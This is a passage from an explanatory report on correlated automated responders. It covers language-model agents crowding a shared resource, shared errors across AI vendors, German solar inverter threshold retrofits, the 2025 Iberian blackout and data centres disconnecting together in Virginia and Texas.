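One OPT model regularly joined the Pythia models instead of the other OPT model because its disposition was closer to theirs, so the groups did not match the model families. Because Johnson chose the starting dispositions and gave the highest ones to the three GPT-2 agents, the main experiment cannot separate the effect of using different models from the effect of giving them different dispositions. The crossover also appeared with random starting dispositions.

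### Well-set randomness, not sameness

Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should run "identical cheap firmware" on the cars. The results do not support this advice if it means giving every car the same model. Johnson lists the winning population as identical language models, but that population's results come from a formula for seven independent coin tosses. Each toss has probability $C/N$, capacity divided by the number of agents, so expected demand equals capacity. The population's success therefore shows the value of well-set randomness. The agents with language models never had the values of $C$ or $N$. The population that did use identical models, with learning, performed worst under scarcity.

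A wrong average may also explain much of the crossover. The seven starting dispositions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with an average of one half. If all the models make the same forecast $f$, the average probability of a request is

$$\tfrac12 f+\tfrac12(1-f)=\tfrac12$$

Expected demand is then 3.5 agents, whatever the forecast and the capacity. To see how much this matters, suppose seven agents have no models and toss either a coin set to $C/N$ or a fair coin.

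| Places | Overload with coins set to $C/N$ | Overload with fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The better choice changes between three and four places, as in Johnson's experiment, although neither population has any diversity, learning or groups. With one place, agents that decide by fair coin flips overload the resource in 94% of rounds, close to the 91.5% that Johnson measured for the different learners with groups. The comparison does not explain the effect of the groups, and it is only approximate because learning can move the dispositions away from their starting values. But it suggests that the mixed populations failed under scarcity mainly because too many agents made requests on average.

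The same average demand of 3.5 made the agents look good when capacity was ample. With five places, the resource rarely overloads, but 1.5 places are idle on average. Johnson also observes that the groups are too small to use all the capacity. A comparison based only on overload ignores this waste, so it favours agents that request too little.

Individual agents' scores need similar care, because an agent could win by holding back and not using the resource. With one place, agents that followed their forecasts won 84% of the time in the population with groups, which Johnson presents as individuals profiting while the system fails. Nearly all of these wins went to agents that held back, because a request could win only in the 8.5% of rounds without an overload.

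### Larger models in a smaller game

The companion study, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, used commercial models and told them both the capacity and the number of agents. When four agents shared a resource with room for two, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models from the same companies overloaded it in 53.8%. Agents that each requested access at random with probability one half would have overloaded it in 31.25%.

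Johnson cites this result as evidence that more capable models coordinate worse. The companion study is more cautious, because the runs also differed in the agents' personality prompts and in how the researchers added randomness. The overload rate also doesn't show whether the larger models' choices were more correlated, since four independent agents that each requested the resource 74% of the time would produce the same rate.

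Other runs show that a wrong average can do great damage even when correlation is low. In these runs, three agents with the same personality prompt, all running on large models, competed for one place.

| Personality of all three agents | Rounds with an overload |
|---|---|
| Cautious | 25% |
| Contrarian | 70% |
| Trend-following | 81% |
| Optimistic | 89% |

Independent agents that each requested the place with probability one third would cause an overload in 25.9% of rounds. The study calculated an effective number of different agents from the correlations between their choices, on a scale from one to three. All four groups scored at least 2.88, and the optimists scored highest. As with the warned drivers, the optimists' choices had low correlation but the wrong average, since they requested the place about nine times out of ten.

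### Do different vendors give independent choices?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of buying models from different vendors. Ezaki and colleagues, who found that groups of agents became nearly unanimous when they shared an identifier, provide more direct evidence by comparing models from different companies. They gave each model the same 64 identifiers and asked it to participate in a group task at target rates between one fifth and one third. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and two of Google's Gemini Flash models agreed in 91% to 95% of cases. Independent choices at the same participation rates would have agreed in 53%.

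If the models participate equally often, this corresponds to a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9. Four agents sharing an identifier and split between Sol and Gemini would then count as little more than one independent agent. This is an estimate, since Ezaki and colleagues did not test mixed groups. The comparison was also exploratory, and they chose the 64 identifiers to distinguish between decision rules, so agreement could differ with ordinary identifiers.

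A model's vendor was a poor guide to its behaviour. Sol and the Gemini models checked whether the identifier was low. GPT-5.4 mini, which comes from the same company as Sol, more often checked whether the identifier was divisible by a certain number than whether it was low. Models with different rules agreed less, so for this task two OpenAI models could be more varied than one OpenAI and one Google model.

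Studies of factual questions also find shared errors across companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection between them, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

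More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. On the set with 60% agreement, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when both models came from the same company, and about 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Buyers who choose the best model from each company may therefore get less variety than they expect.

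Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to screen job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview from any firm, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Six firms choosing at random would have excluded almost as many applicants as these 20 did. Some of the agreement between firms is presumably justified, because some applicants were a poor match for the job.

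More recent studies also found that different models tend to make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. At the average correlation of 0.77, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Part of the correlation may come from surprising events that no forecaster could have predicted. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

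Models can crowd the same resource when they are right, as well as when they share an error. Two perfect models, for example, might both identify the emptier server and send their requests there. Tests of knowledge can therefore understate how often models would crowd a resource. An operator needs to compare the models' actions in the actual task, including cases where they are right.

### When a mixture can beat coin tosses

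Lasting differences between models can be very useful if they suit the capacity. Let agent $i$ act with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, and let $\bar p$ be the average probability. The variance of the number that act is

$$\mathrm{Var}(S)=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)=N\bar p(1-\bar p)-\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The first term on the right is the variance when every agent has the same probability of acting. Differences between agents reduce the variance. In the extreme case, half the agents always act and the other half never do, so the total is always the same. The agents don't need to communicate, because each agent's model determines its role.

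In the server experiment, all agents running GPT-6.1 Sol chose the large server after its first success, while those running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose it 32% of the time. At those rates, a group of six Sol agents and three Gemini agents would complete about 7.7 jobs on average, compared with 6.0 for nine Sol agents and 7.4 for the independent-choice benchmark. The agents could not see one another, so mixing models should not change their choices, but nobody has tested this mixed group.

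Replacing the Gemini agents with Claude Haiku 5.5, which also always chose the large server, would remove the whole benefit, even though the agents would still come from two vendors. The right proportions also depend on the task. If the large server recovered with room for only three jobs, the six Sol agents would overload it by themselves. As with warning only some of the AI drivers, an operator would have to keep remeasuring the models and adjusting the mixture.

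### Operators with a narrower range of choices

Differences in what responders are allowed to do can matter more than differences between their models. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) simulated a power grid on which some operators use AI and others do not. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, their working paper from the research organisation RAND, has not had formal peer review. Some operators generate electricity, while others, called load aggregators, manage the consumption of many customers. All choose power levels, and a large penalty applies when production and consumption do not match.

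Tapia and colleagues simulated four possible uses of AI by changing the operators' decision rules rather than by including trained AI models. With AI, operators could consider more options, decide more often, lose their communication links less often, or choose the best option more reliably. For each use, the researchers varied the number of operators with AI and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps.

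Only the wider range of options caused trouble as more operators gained it. Operators with AI could move to any permitted power level, while those without it could only choose levels close to their current one. The grid reached a good result and stayed there when a few operators had AI, but when many did, more simulation runs reached a much worse equilibrium, and none of those runs recovered.

The decision rule explains why. Operators usually choose a good option but occasionally a poor one. The next operator can correct a poor choice made from a narrow range, but a poor choice from the full range can create a mismatch too large to correct, and the next operator may also make a mistake. The operators without AI acted as a buffer because they could make only small changes. Nothing in the simulation suggests that human judgement or a different model provided the protection.

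Restricting every operator to small changes also prevented the slide, but the final result was about 60 times further from the best value, which is close to zero, than when a few operators used AI. It was still nearly five times closer to the best value than the bad equilibrium was. This restriction resembles the Dutch ramp limit for batteries. Tapia and colleagues suggest limiting the range of AI decisions or using AI in less critical positions.

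The simulation is weak evidence about correlated responses because only one operator changes its plan at each step, so it cannot show what happens when many react at once. It also leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they based the simulation on.

### What a second model costs

The clearest measurement of the accuracy lost by adding weaker models comes from the Colombian law test. The best single model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, but a majority vote among 15 models was right on only 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including most of the questions the vote got wrong. Infrastructure responders usually act separately instead of voting, so the loss in a mixed fleet could be larger or smaller, depending on how often each model acts and how serious its mistakes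 are.

Whether the performance lost by adding a weaker model is acceptable depends on how often the models fail together. Suppose a fleet has 100 units of 10 MW each, all running a model that fails in 1% of events, and half of them switch to a weaker model that fails in 2%. When a model fails, none of the units running it respond.

| Fleet | Average response lost | All 1,000 MW fail to respond |
|---|---|---|
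| Better model only | 10 MW | once in 100 events |
| Both models, independent failures | 15 MW | once in 5,000 events |
| Both models, failures with a correlation of 0.5 | 15 MW | once in 140 events |
| Both models, weaker one always fails when the better one does | 15 MW | once in 100 events |

The weaker model lowers average response by 5 MW in every mixed fleet. If the failures are independent, total failures become fifty times rarer, which would justify the loss for most grids. With a correlation of 0.5, they fall by less than a third, and in the last row the operator pays for a second model but gets no protection against a total failure. Kim and colleagues' findings make this trade-off harder, since a more accurate second model reduces performance less but is more likely to share the first one's errors.

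Running several models also takes more work, because each needs its own connection to the equipment, tests and updates. Comparing every pair takes one comparison for two models but ten for five, and updating one of the five means repeating four comparisons. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on AI monocultures, recommends varying models, training and prompts, but warns that this may require accepting less consistency or efficiency from individual agents. It gives no figures for that loss, so operators would have to estimate it for their own systems.

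For a task like the server choice, private random numbers may achieve much of the same benefit as mixing models, with less work. Nine agents on Sol completed about 7.4 jobs using random numbers, compared with a calculated 7.7 for the mixture with Gemini, and the operator had only one model to maintain. Random numbers do not protect against a fault in that model, so a second model is most valuable where such a fault could disable the whole fleet.

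## Germany's solar inverters: spreading the frequency at which they switch off

Responders can also differ in a single setting, and changing a setting usually takes less work than maintaining a second model. Germany has done this on a large scale with solar inverters, which until 2011 switched off as soon as the grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz. From 2012, grid operators reset many of the older ones so that they would no longer all switch off together. The inverters follow a fixed rule and contain no AI, but the programme amounts to a full-scale test of local thresholds.

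### A value that every inverter reaches at once

The large generators on the continental European grid turn in step, so the frequency is nearly the same in Portugal as in Poland, apart from brief local deviations. An inverter can therefore measure it at its own connection without any communication, but inverters with the same switch-off threshold also switch off at practically the same moment.

The old rule made sense for a single solar system, because disconnecting at a high frequency reduces the grid's surplus, but it became dangerous when many systems followed it. *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry (BMWi), cites a study by the consultancy Ecofys, which found that about 9 GW of solar capacity could shut down abruptly if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz in sunny weather. The reserve for the whole continental grid can replace only 3 GW.

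Suppose a surplus of 1 GW pushes the frequency to 50.2 Hz, and 10 GW of solar output disconnects. The surplus becomes a shortage of 9 GW, and 6 GW is still missing after the reserve is fully used. The frequency then falls, possibly as far as 49.5 Hz. According to BMWi, German wind, biomass, cogeneration and small hydroelectric plants with a capacity of 27 GW would have shut down at that frequency and deepened the shortage.

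### Spread thresholds and droop

Now suppose that the same 10 GW switches off at values spread evenly from 50.2 to 51.5 Hz. The range covers 130 hundredths of a hertz, so the output lost per hundredth is

$$\frac{10{,}000\ \text{MW}}{130} \approx 77\ \text{MW}$$

In the example, the frequency rises to about 50.33 Hz. By then 1,000 MW has disconnected, the surplus is gone, and the other 9,000 MW keeps running.

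Random disconnection could remove the same capacity on average, but somebody would have to signal to the inverters that a tenth of the capacity should disconnect. With spread thresholds, the frequency provides that signal because it keeps rising until enough output has disconnected. The inverters can therefore come close to the coordinated maximum without a coordinator. They will be less precise if the frequency rises very fast, since more of them may pass their thresholds before the first disconnections slow the rise.

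Most modern inverters can also lower their output gradually, which engineers call droop. In a simplified version, an inverter that was producing $P_0$ reduces its output in a straight line between the same two frequencies:

$$P(f) = P_0\left(1-\frac{f-50.2}{1.3}\right)$$

At 50.33 Hz, every inverter cuts its output by a tenth, which again adds up to 1,000 MW. Droop prevents the overshoot by keeping each response in proportion to the surplus, even though all the inverters do the same thing at the same time. Spread thresholds imitate this proportional response with inverters that can only be on or off.

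Bernd Engel, a grid expert at the Technical University of Braunschweig, confirms in pv Europe's *Fact check no increased blackout risk when sun out* that since 2012, German solar systems have reduced their output continuously instead of switching off.

### Resetting the older systems

Older systems needed a retrofit, under rules set out in Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (2012). The ordinance applies mainly to systems of more than 10 kW on the low-voltage grid that began operating between September 2005 and the end of 2011, but it also covers some older and larger ones.

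Droop was the preferred solution for these systems too. If an inverter could not meet the current droop standard, technicians were to set an older droop curve. They assigned a fixed switch-off frequency only if droop would have required a new inverter. If changing the switch-off frequency would also have required a new inverter, they left the system unchanged.

On the low-voltage grid, the fixed switch-off frequencies run from 50.25 to 51.00 Hz in steps of 0.05 Hz. Inverters that can be set only in tenths of a hertz use 50.3, 50.4 and so on, and those with finer settings use the values in between. The transmission operators chose each inverter's value to spread the switch-off points evenly over the affected capacity in their area. If 10 GW were divided equally among these 16 values, each step would disconnect 625 MW, well within the reserve of 3,000 MW. The actual steps were presumably smaller,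 because many inverters could use droop.

An inverter with a fixed value may reconnect at least 30 seconds after the frequency falls back to or below that value. If the frequency falls slowly, inverters with different values reconnect at different times. If it drops past all the values within a few seconds, inverters with the minimum delay will reconnect almost together. The ordinance does not add a random delay like the one in British car chargers.

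Some solar systems sit behind a separate protection device that can disconnect them from the grid. The ordinance requires grid operators to reset this device to 51.5 Hz as well, because a device left at its old setting could disconnect every inverter behind it, even if the inverters' own switch-off frequencies were spread out.

*Retrofitting of PV systems to solve 50.2 Hz problem planned* (2011) gives an expected total of about 315,000 systems, while pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) gives 200,000. Exemptions may explain part of the difference, for example those for inverters that already followed a transitional rule from March 2011.

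The ordinance took effect in July 2012 and set deadlines of August 2013 for systems above 100 kW, May 2014 for those above 30 kW and December 2014 for the rest. About 90,000 systems between 30 and 100 kW were due by May 2014, but pv magazine reported that coordinating the grid operators, owners, installers and manufacturers delayed the work. Even on the official schedule, the last inverters would have kept their old setting for more than three years after the 2011 study.

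FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), from a German forum for grid engineering, estimated that the solar retrofits would cost 65 to 175 million euros. That is roughly 200 to 560 euros for each of 315,000 systems. The study did not quantify some costs, including management by grid operators and inverter manufacturers, so the total may have been higher. Grid operators could recover half of the cost through grid fees. The other half came from the surcharge on electricity bills that paid for renewable energy, according to Ecolex, a database of environmental law. Electricity customers therefore paid for the retrofit, and solar owners paid extra only if they insisted on a more expensive technician.

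### Refrigerators that read the frequency

Engineers have proposed refrigerators that measure the grid frequency and switch off early during a power shortage. Unlike a solar inverter, which can return to normal as soon as the frequency does, a refrigerator warms up while it is off and then has to cool down again. *Effects of dynamic-demand-control appliances on the power grid frequency* (2017) lists synchronization among the problems of using household appliances in this way.

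Suppose a million refrigerators each draw 100 watts when running and run a quarter of the time. Their temperatures differ, so they start at different moments, and together they draw about 25 MW. When the grid frequency drops, they all switch off, cutting demand by 25 MW. If they stay off long enough for most of them to become too warm and then all resume at the same frequency, they can draw up to 100 MW at once. Their temperatures are then similar, so they may keep starting and stopping together for some time.

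Angeli and Kountouriotis (2012) designed refrigerators that switch at random to prevent this (*A stochastic approach to dynamic-demand refrigerator control*). *Fast and Reliable Primary Frequency Reserves From Refrigerators with Decentralized Stochastic Control* (2016) applies random switching to the reserves that must act fastest after a disturbance.

Speed is where randomness has a price. If each refrigerator reacts at random with an average rate of $r$ per minute, the share that has reacted after $t$ minutes is

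$$1-e^{-rt}$$

At one reaction per minute, only 15% of the refrigerators have reacted after ten seconds. At ten per minute, 81% have, but a refrigerator that kept switching at that rate would start or stop every six seconds and soon wear out its compressor. A controller could reduce this wear, though not eliminate it, by raising the rate only during disturbances.

*Frequency regulation with thermostatically controlled loads* (2020) compared random and fixed switching rules in a simulation of a large grid with 140 nodes. According to the paper, higher rates of random switching can make appliances switch more often, which is generally undesirable. The simulation also left out some temperature limits for the randomized appliances, because fixed limits would have reduced how much those appliances helped the grid. Its results for random switching may therefore be somewhat optimistic for a refrigerator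 that has to keep food within a narrow temperature range.

In the same simulation, appliances did not synchronize under a fixed rule whose frequency thresholds satisfied a design condition. The condition accounts for how strongly the appliances' combined demand moves the frequency. Both randomness and suitable thresholds can therefore keep appliances from synchronizing.

### When disconnecting makes the problem worse

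Local thresholds lower correlation only if they differ from one another or if the measured quantity differs from place to place. Spreading the thresholds works reliably only when a disconnection reduces the disturbance that triggered it.

Let $u$ be the distance by which a disturbance alone would push the measured value past the lowest threshold. For each further unit, $k$ megawatts disconnect, and every megawatt that disconnects moves the measured value by $a$. When solar systems leave at a high frequency, they push the frequency back down, so it settles at a distance $x$ past the lowest threshold:

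$$x = u - akx \quad\Rightarrow\quad x=\frac{u}{1+ak}$$

Now suppose that each disconnection pushes the value further in the same direction. Then

$$x = u + akx \quad\Rightarrow\quad x=\frac{u}{1-ak}$$

This has a stable solution only if $ak$ is below 1. Otherwise, each disconnection triggers at least as much again, and everything leaves.

Suppose 5,000 MW of plants disconnect on high voltage, with thresholds spread evenly over 20 kilovolts (kV), or 250 MW per kV. If each 100 MW that disconnects raises the voltage by 0.3 kV, $ak$ is 0.75. A disturbance that pushes the voltage 1 kV past the lowest threshold then grows to 4 kV past it, and 1,000 MW disconnects. If the thresholds are spread over only 10 kV, $ak$ is 1.5 and all 5,000 MW disconnects. Spreading the thresholds can slow such a cascade or sometimes stop it, but keeping the plants connected prevents it.

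German plants that disconnected at 49.5 Hz could make a shortage worse, because losing their production lowers the frequency further. An amendment to the German ordinance therefore requires these plants to stay connected from 47.5 to 50.2 Hz and spreads only their upper switch-off values evenly, up to 51.5 Hz. BMWi expected the amendment to affect about 21,000 plants.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls it the most severe blackout on the European grid in over 20 years and the first driven by high voltage. Voltage, unlike frequency, varies from place to place, so plants that disconnect at a voltage threshold should be less likely to do so at the same moment. The first large losses of generation were indeed seconds apart and in different provinces.

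| Time | Output lost | Place | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW | Granada | wind, photovoltaic, solar thermal |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW | Badajoz | photovoltaic, solar thermal |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW | Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville, Cáceres | photovoltaic, wind |

Each loss raised the voltage for the plants that remained. Many of Spain's renewable plants helped hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the current that flows back and forth without delivering energy. They absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, and stopped when they disconnected. By 12:33:19 the peninsula was falling out of step with the rest of Europe, and two seconds later it had lost its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco.

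Spain's rules left almost no margin between the voltages allowed on the grid and those at which generators could disconnect. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarizes the final report, reports that Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV temporarily, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they had entered service. Most of Europe operates this grid level between 380 and 420 kV. According to EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, Spanish inverter-based plants typically trip after about one second at 11% above the nominal voltage on the 400 kV grid (444 kV) and at 16% above it on lower-voltage grids.

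The final report found that some plants had overvoltage thresholds below the required limits, and that some tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that at least ten disconnections did not meet the requirements. But a short delay would not have protected every plant. The voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, according to *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), which reproduces part of the final report.

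The number of early losses caused by overvoltage settings is uncertain. The transformer in Granada tripped on overvoltage protection, but the panel could not establish the cause of most of the trips that followed over the next 20 seconds or so. In the second event, instruments at one substation showed 435.4 kV at the time of the trip, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout new expert panel report*. That is barely above the lower of the two limits, and the loss of the plants may have affected the reading. The evidence for a cascade of overvoltage trips is much stronger for the final seconds than for the early losses.

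Shared equipment also made plants disconnect at the same time. When the transformer in Granada disconnected, it cut off all 355 MW of generation behind it. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that many Spanish renewable plants connect through substations owned by third parties, which overvoltage protection disconnected during the cascade. The German ordinance had dealt with the equivalent problem for frequency by changing the settings of the protection devices between the solar systems and the grid.

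Small rooftop systems probably contributed to the loss as well. Data from two inverter manufacturers showed that more of these systems tripped as the voltage on the transmission grid rose. Grid operators could not see or control most of them, so the rooftop share of the loss is an estimate.

The automatic defences worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. They disconnect customers when the frequency falls, which helps when production is short. But EPRI points out that disconnecting customers can sometimes raise the voltage further, so a response triggered by low frequency can worsen a voltage problem.

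In its voluntary recommendations, the panel called for grid operators to check plants' protection settings, including minimum delays, and to investigate every unexpected trip, so that they find bad settings before a crisis. It also recommended that small solar systems be able to ride through high voltage, and that Spain keep its grid within the usual European range of 380 to 420 kV, which would leave at least 15 kV below the point where generators may disconnect. Plants should also adjust their reactive power to the voltage, the equivalent of droop for voltage, so that they counteract a rise instead of adding to it.

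The companies involved emphasize different parts of this account. Red Eléctrica (2026), the Spanish grid operator, says the report clears it and lists incorrect disconnections by generators among the root causes. EPRI's review, which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, stresses weak voltage control across the system. The final report supports both points and assigns no liability.

### Who loses output first

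Spreading the thresholds divides the lost output unequally among systems. In the 10 GW example, if the frequency peaks at 50.5 Hz, systems with thresholds below that value lose all their output and the others lose none.

| Arrangement | Systems affected | Loss for each affected system |
|---|---|---|
| All at 50.2 Hz | 100% | 100% |
| Spread evenly from 50.2 to 51.5 Hz | 23% | 100% |
| Droop over the same range | 100% | 23% |

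The same systems also switch off first every time, since an inverter set to 50.25 Hz always reaches its limit before one set to 50.95 Hz. The German ordinance spreads the settings evenly over capacity, which protects the grid but does not spread the losses evenly among owners. Its fixed settings for the medium-voltage grid start at 51.05 Hz, above the highest setting for the low-voltage grid, so the generally smaller systems on the low-voltage grid switch off first. Systems of up to 10 kW that were exempt from the retrofit keep their old setting and can switch off at 50.2 Hz, before all the others. The exemption is safe only if their combined output stays well below 3,000 MW.

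The financial losses are small. A 20 kW system that loses an hour of full output forgoes 20 kWh, worth 4 euros at an assumed price of 20 cents per kWh. Rotating the switch-off frequencies each year would be fairer, but it would require another technician's visit, which would cost far more than the likely loss. An inverter that could draw a new random frequency after each event would share the losses without a visit. Droop shares them within every event, which is another reason to prefer it where the equipment allows.

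A German solar system that disconnects early at high frequency spares its neighbours from having to disconnect, but a Spanish plant that disconnected early at high voltage made its neighbours more likely to disconnect too. Disconnecting early protected the owner's equipment and passed part of the risk on to everyone else. A plant that stays connected bears more of that risk itself, so owners have a reason to choose sensitive settings unless grid operators check them.

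## Data centres that leave the grid together: one required response instead of many

Large electricity users can also protect themselves by disconnecting, as the Spanish power plants did. When the grid voltage dips, a data centre's equipment can move the whole building to batteries and diesel generators. The computers keep running, but the grid suddenly has more power than its remaining customers use. This has happened on a large scale three times since 2024 in northern Virginia, where many data centres stand close together.

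Many of these data centres run AI, but the responders that disconnect them from the grid are power supplies and protection devices that follow fixed rules. In most of the other cases, designers tried to make responders act differently from one another. The new rules for data centres instead require the same harmless response from all of them, which is to stay connected through a short disturbance, known as ride-through.

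### Six dips in 82 seconds

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's power grids. Its *Incident Review* reconstructs the first of the three events. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that shields a 230 kV line from lightning failed and short-circuited the line. The grid's protection worked as designed and disconnected the line within a twentieth of a second.

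Many short circuits disappear by themselves, for example when a branch falls off the line, so automatic equipment switches the line back on in case the fault has cleared. This fault was permanent, and every attempt caused another voltage dip. In the second and third attempts, the two ends of the line switched on several seconds apart, which caused two dips per attempt instead of one.

| Dip | Seconds after the first | Length | Cause |
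|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 ms | original fault |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 ms | first attempt, both ends |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 ms | second attempt, one end |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 ms | second attempt, other end |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 ms | third attempt, one end |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 ms | third attempt, other end |

The voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal during the dips. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centres and all disconnected by the customers' own equipment. About 1,260 MW of this disconnected at the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours.

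The frequency rose from 60 Hz to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage climbed to 7% above normal, and operators had to switch off voltage-support equipment. Neither value was dangerous, but the operators had not expected the loss because they have traditionally planned for a large power plant failing, not for so many customers disconnecting at once.

### How a data centre decides to leave

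An uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, can take over from the grid almost instantly. Some data centres use large units of 2–5 MW each, and others put small units of 3–4 kW in every rack of computers. According to NERC, three kinds of behaviour were common in the 2024 event.

A battery UPS powers the computers during a voltage dip and reconnects them to the grid once the voltage is normal again, so the grid loses the load only briefly. A rotary UPS uses a spinning flywheel's energy while it starts a diesel engine. The load does not return quickly after the dip, and staff typically have to switch the building back to the grid by hand.

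The third behaviour comes from a counter, which data centres can add to a battery UPS. Let $t_n$ be the time of the $n$th dip. A counter set to $k$ dips within $T$ seconds moves the building to backup power at the first dip for which

$$t_n - t_{n-k+1} \le T$$

Three dips within one minute typically keep the building on backup until somebody reconnects it manually. Presumably, owners see repeated dips as a warning of a longer outage, and their batteries last only until a generator starts.

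The first three dips in Virginia occurred within 15.9 seconds, so every counter with the typical setting reached its limit at the same moment. The buildings had different owners and equipment but received the same signal and had the same threshold. A counter set to five dips within a minute would never have reached its limit, because the fifth dip came more than a minute after the first, and the sixth more than a minute after the second.

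Grid companies could also change how they test a faulty line. If both ends had always switched on together, and the second and third attempts had each come a minute after the previous one, no minute would have contained three dips. But a line whose fault needs a few seconds to clear would stay out of service longer. NERC recommends that grid companies consider the possible loss of load when they configure these attempts.

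### The larger loss of July 2026

PJM operates the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, including northern Virginia. *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, on its news site PJM Inside Lines, describes the latest event. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a 230 kV line out of service. The protection again worked correctly, but data centres drawing 2,970 MW moved to backup power. This raised the voltage on the grid, which caused a second group of data centres drawing 1,099 MW to leave.

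The two groups add up to 4,069 MW, while total demand in PJM's area fell by 3,779 MW, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. Henry's *Large Load Risk* puts the loss at roughly 3,000 MW, close to the first group alone. By PJM's count, the loss was about two and a half times as large as the one in 2024 or a similar one on 17 February 2025.

As in the Spanish blackout, one loss set off another. The second loss was 37% as large as the first. If each loss had set off another 37% as large, the total would have approached 4,700 MW, but the cascade stopped after two. It could have gone further if more data centres had been close to their upper voltage limit.

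PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine of the permitted 30 minutes. The nine minutes are the time the grid needed to adjust, not the time the data centres ran on their own generators.

Removing the counters might not have prevented this event. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, blamed equipment that is too sensitive to voltage and disconnects too early. He compared it to wind and solar inverters, whose settings once made them disconnect during minor disturbances. PJM responded to the inverter problem in 2019 with voluntary guidelines.

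### What Texas could lose at once

Texas has its own grid, which is much smaller than the eastern one, so a loss of the same size moves the frequency further. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has set 3,200 MW as the largest sudden loss of demand its grid can take while keeping the frequency stable. The Virginia loss of 2026 would have exceeded that limit.

The losses recorded in Texas so far have been smaller. ERCOT (2025) lists 13 events from 2020 to 2023 in which one or more large customers sharply reduced their demand after a fault. Electricity Forum's *ERCOT Concerns tied to Crypto Mining* gives a later count of 26 such events over two years.

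In a study for ERCOT, *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads*, Cheng (2026) simulated short circuits at 147 points on the grid, with about 20 GW of large customers connected, to find out how large a loss could become. Cheng identified four groups in which a single fault could disconnect far more than the limit.

| Group | Approved capacity | Could disconnect in one fault |
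|---|---|---|
| North and North Central Texas, first group | 6,684 MW | 5,957 MW |
| North and North Central Texas, second group | 6,510 MW | 5,791 MW |
| West Texas, first group | 5,760 MW | 5,438 MW |
| West Texas, second group | 6,141 MW | 5,914 MW |

Between 89% and 96% of each group's capacity would leave the grid together. A grid planner gets almost no benefit from the group being split across separate sites, because it acts as one customer of nearly 6,000 MW.

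The simulation assumes that every site uses its full approved capacity. For now, each group uses less than 3,200 MW, and ERCOT may restrict a group that is about to exceed that level. If all four groups needed their full capacity but ERCOT held each to 3,200 MW, 44% to 52% of their capacity would stand idle. This would be a large loss of efficiency, and it gives owners their own reason to want ride-through.

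### Grid companies without adequate models

In May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. The alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), covers how grid companies model, study, commission and operate "computational loads", which include AI data centres and cryptocurrency mines. An earlier alert had shown that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for such customers, according to EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*. Power supplies, cooling systems and backup generators can change a site's demand so quickly that planning models may miss the change.

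A data centre's response to a voltage dip is hard to model because it depends on many separate settings. Each manufacturer programs its own UPS, and each owner can add rules such as a dip counter. Two data centres of the same size can therefore react differently to the same dip, so a grid company that knows only their size cannot tell how much demand it will lose.

NERC addressed the alert to grid companies because data centres are not yet subject to its standards. On 16 July, six days before the largest loss, the federal energy regulator FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by the end of the year. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* reports that NERC must also propose criteria for registering the operators of computational loads, which would make them directly accountable.

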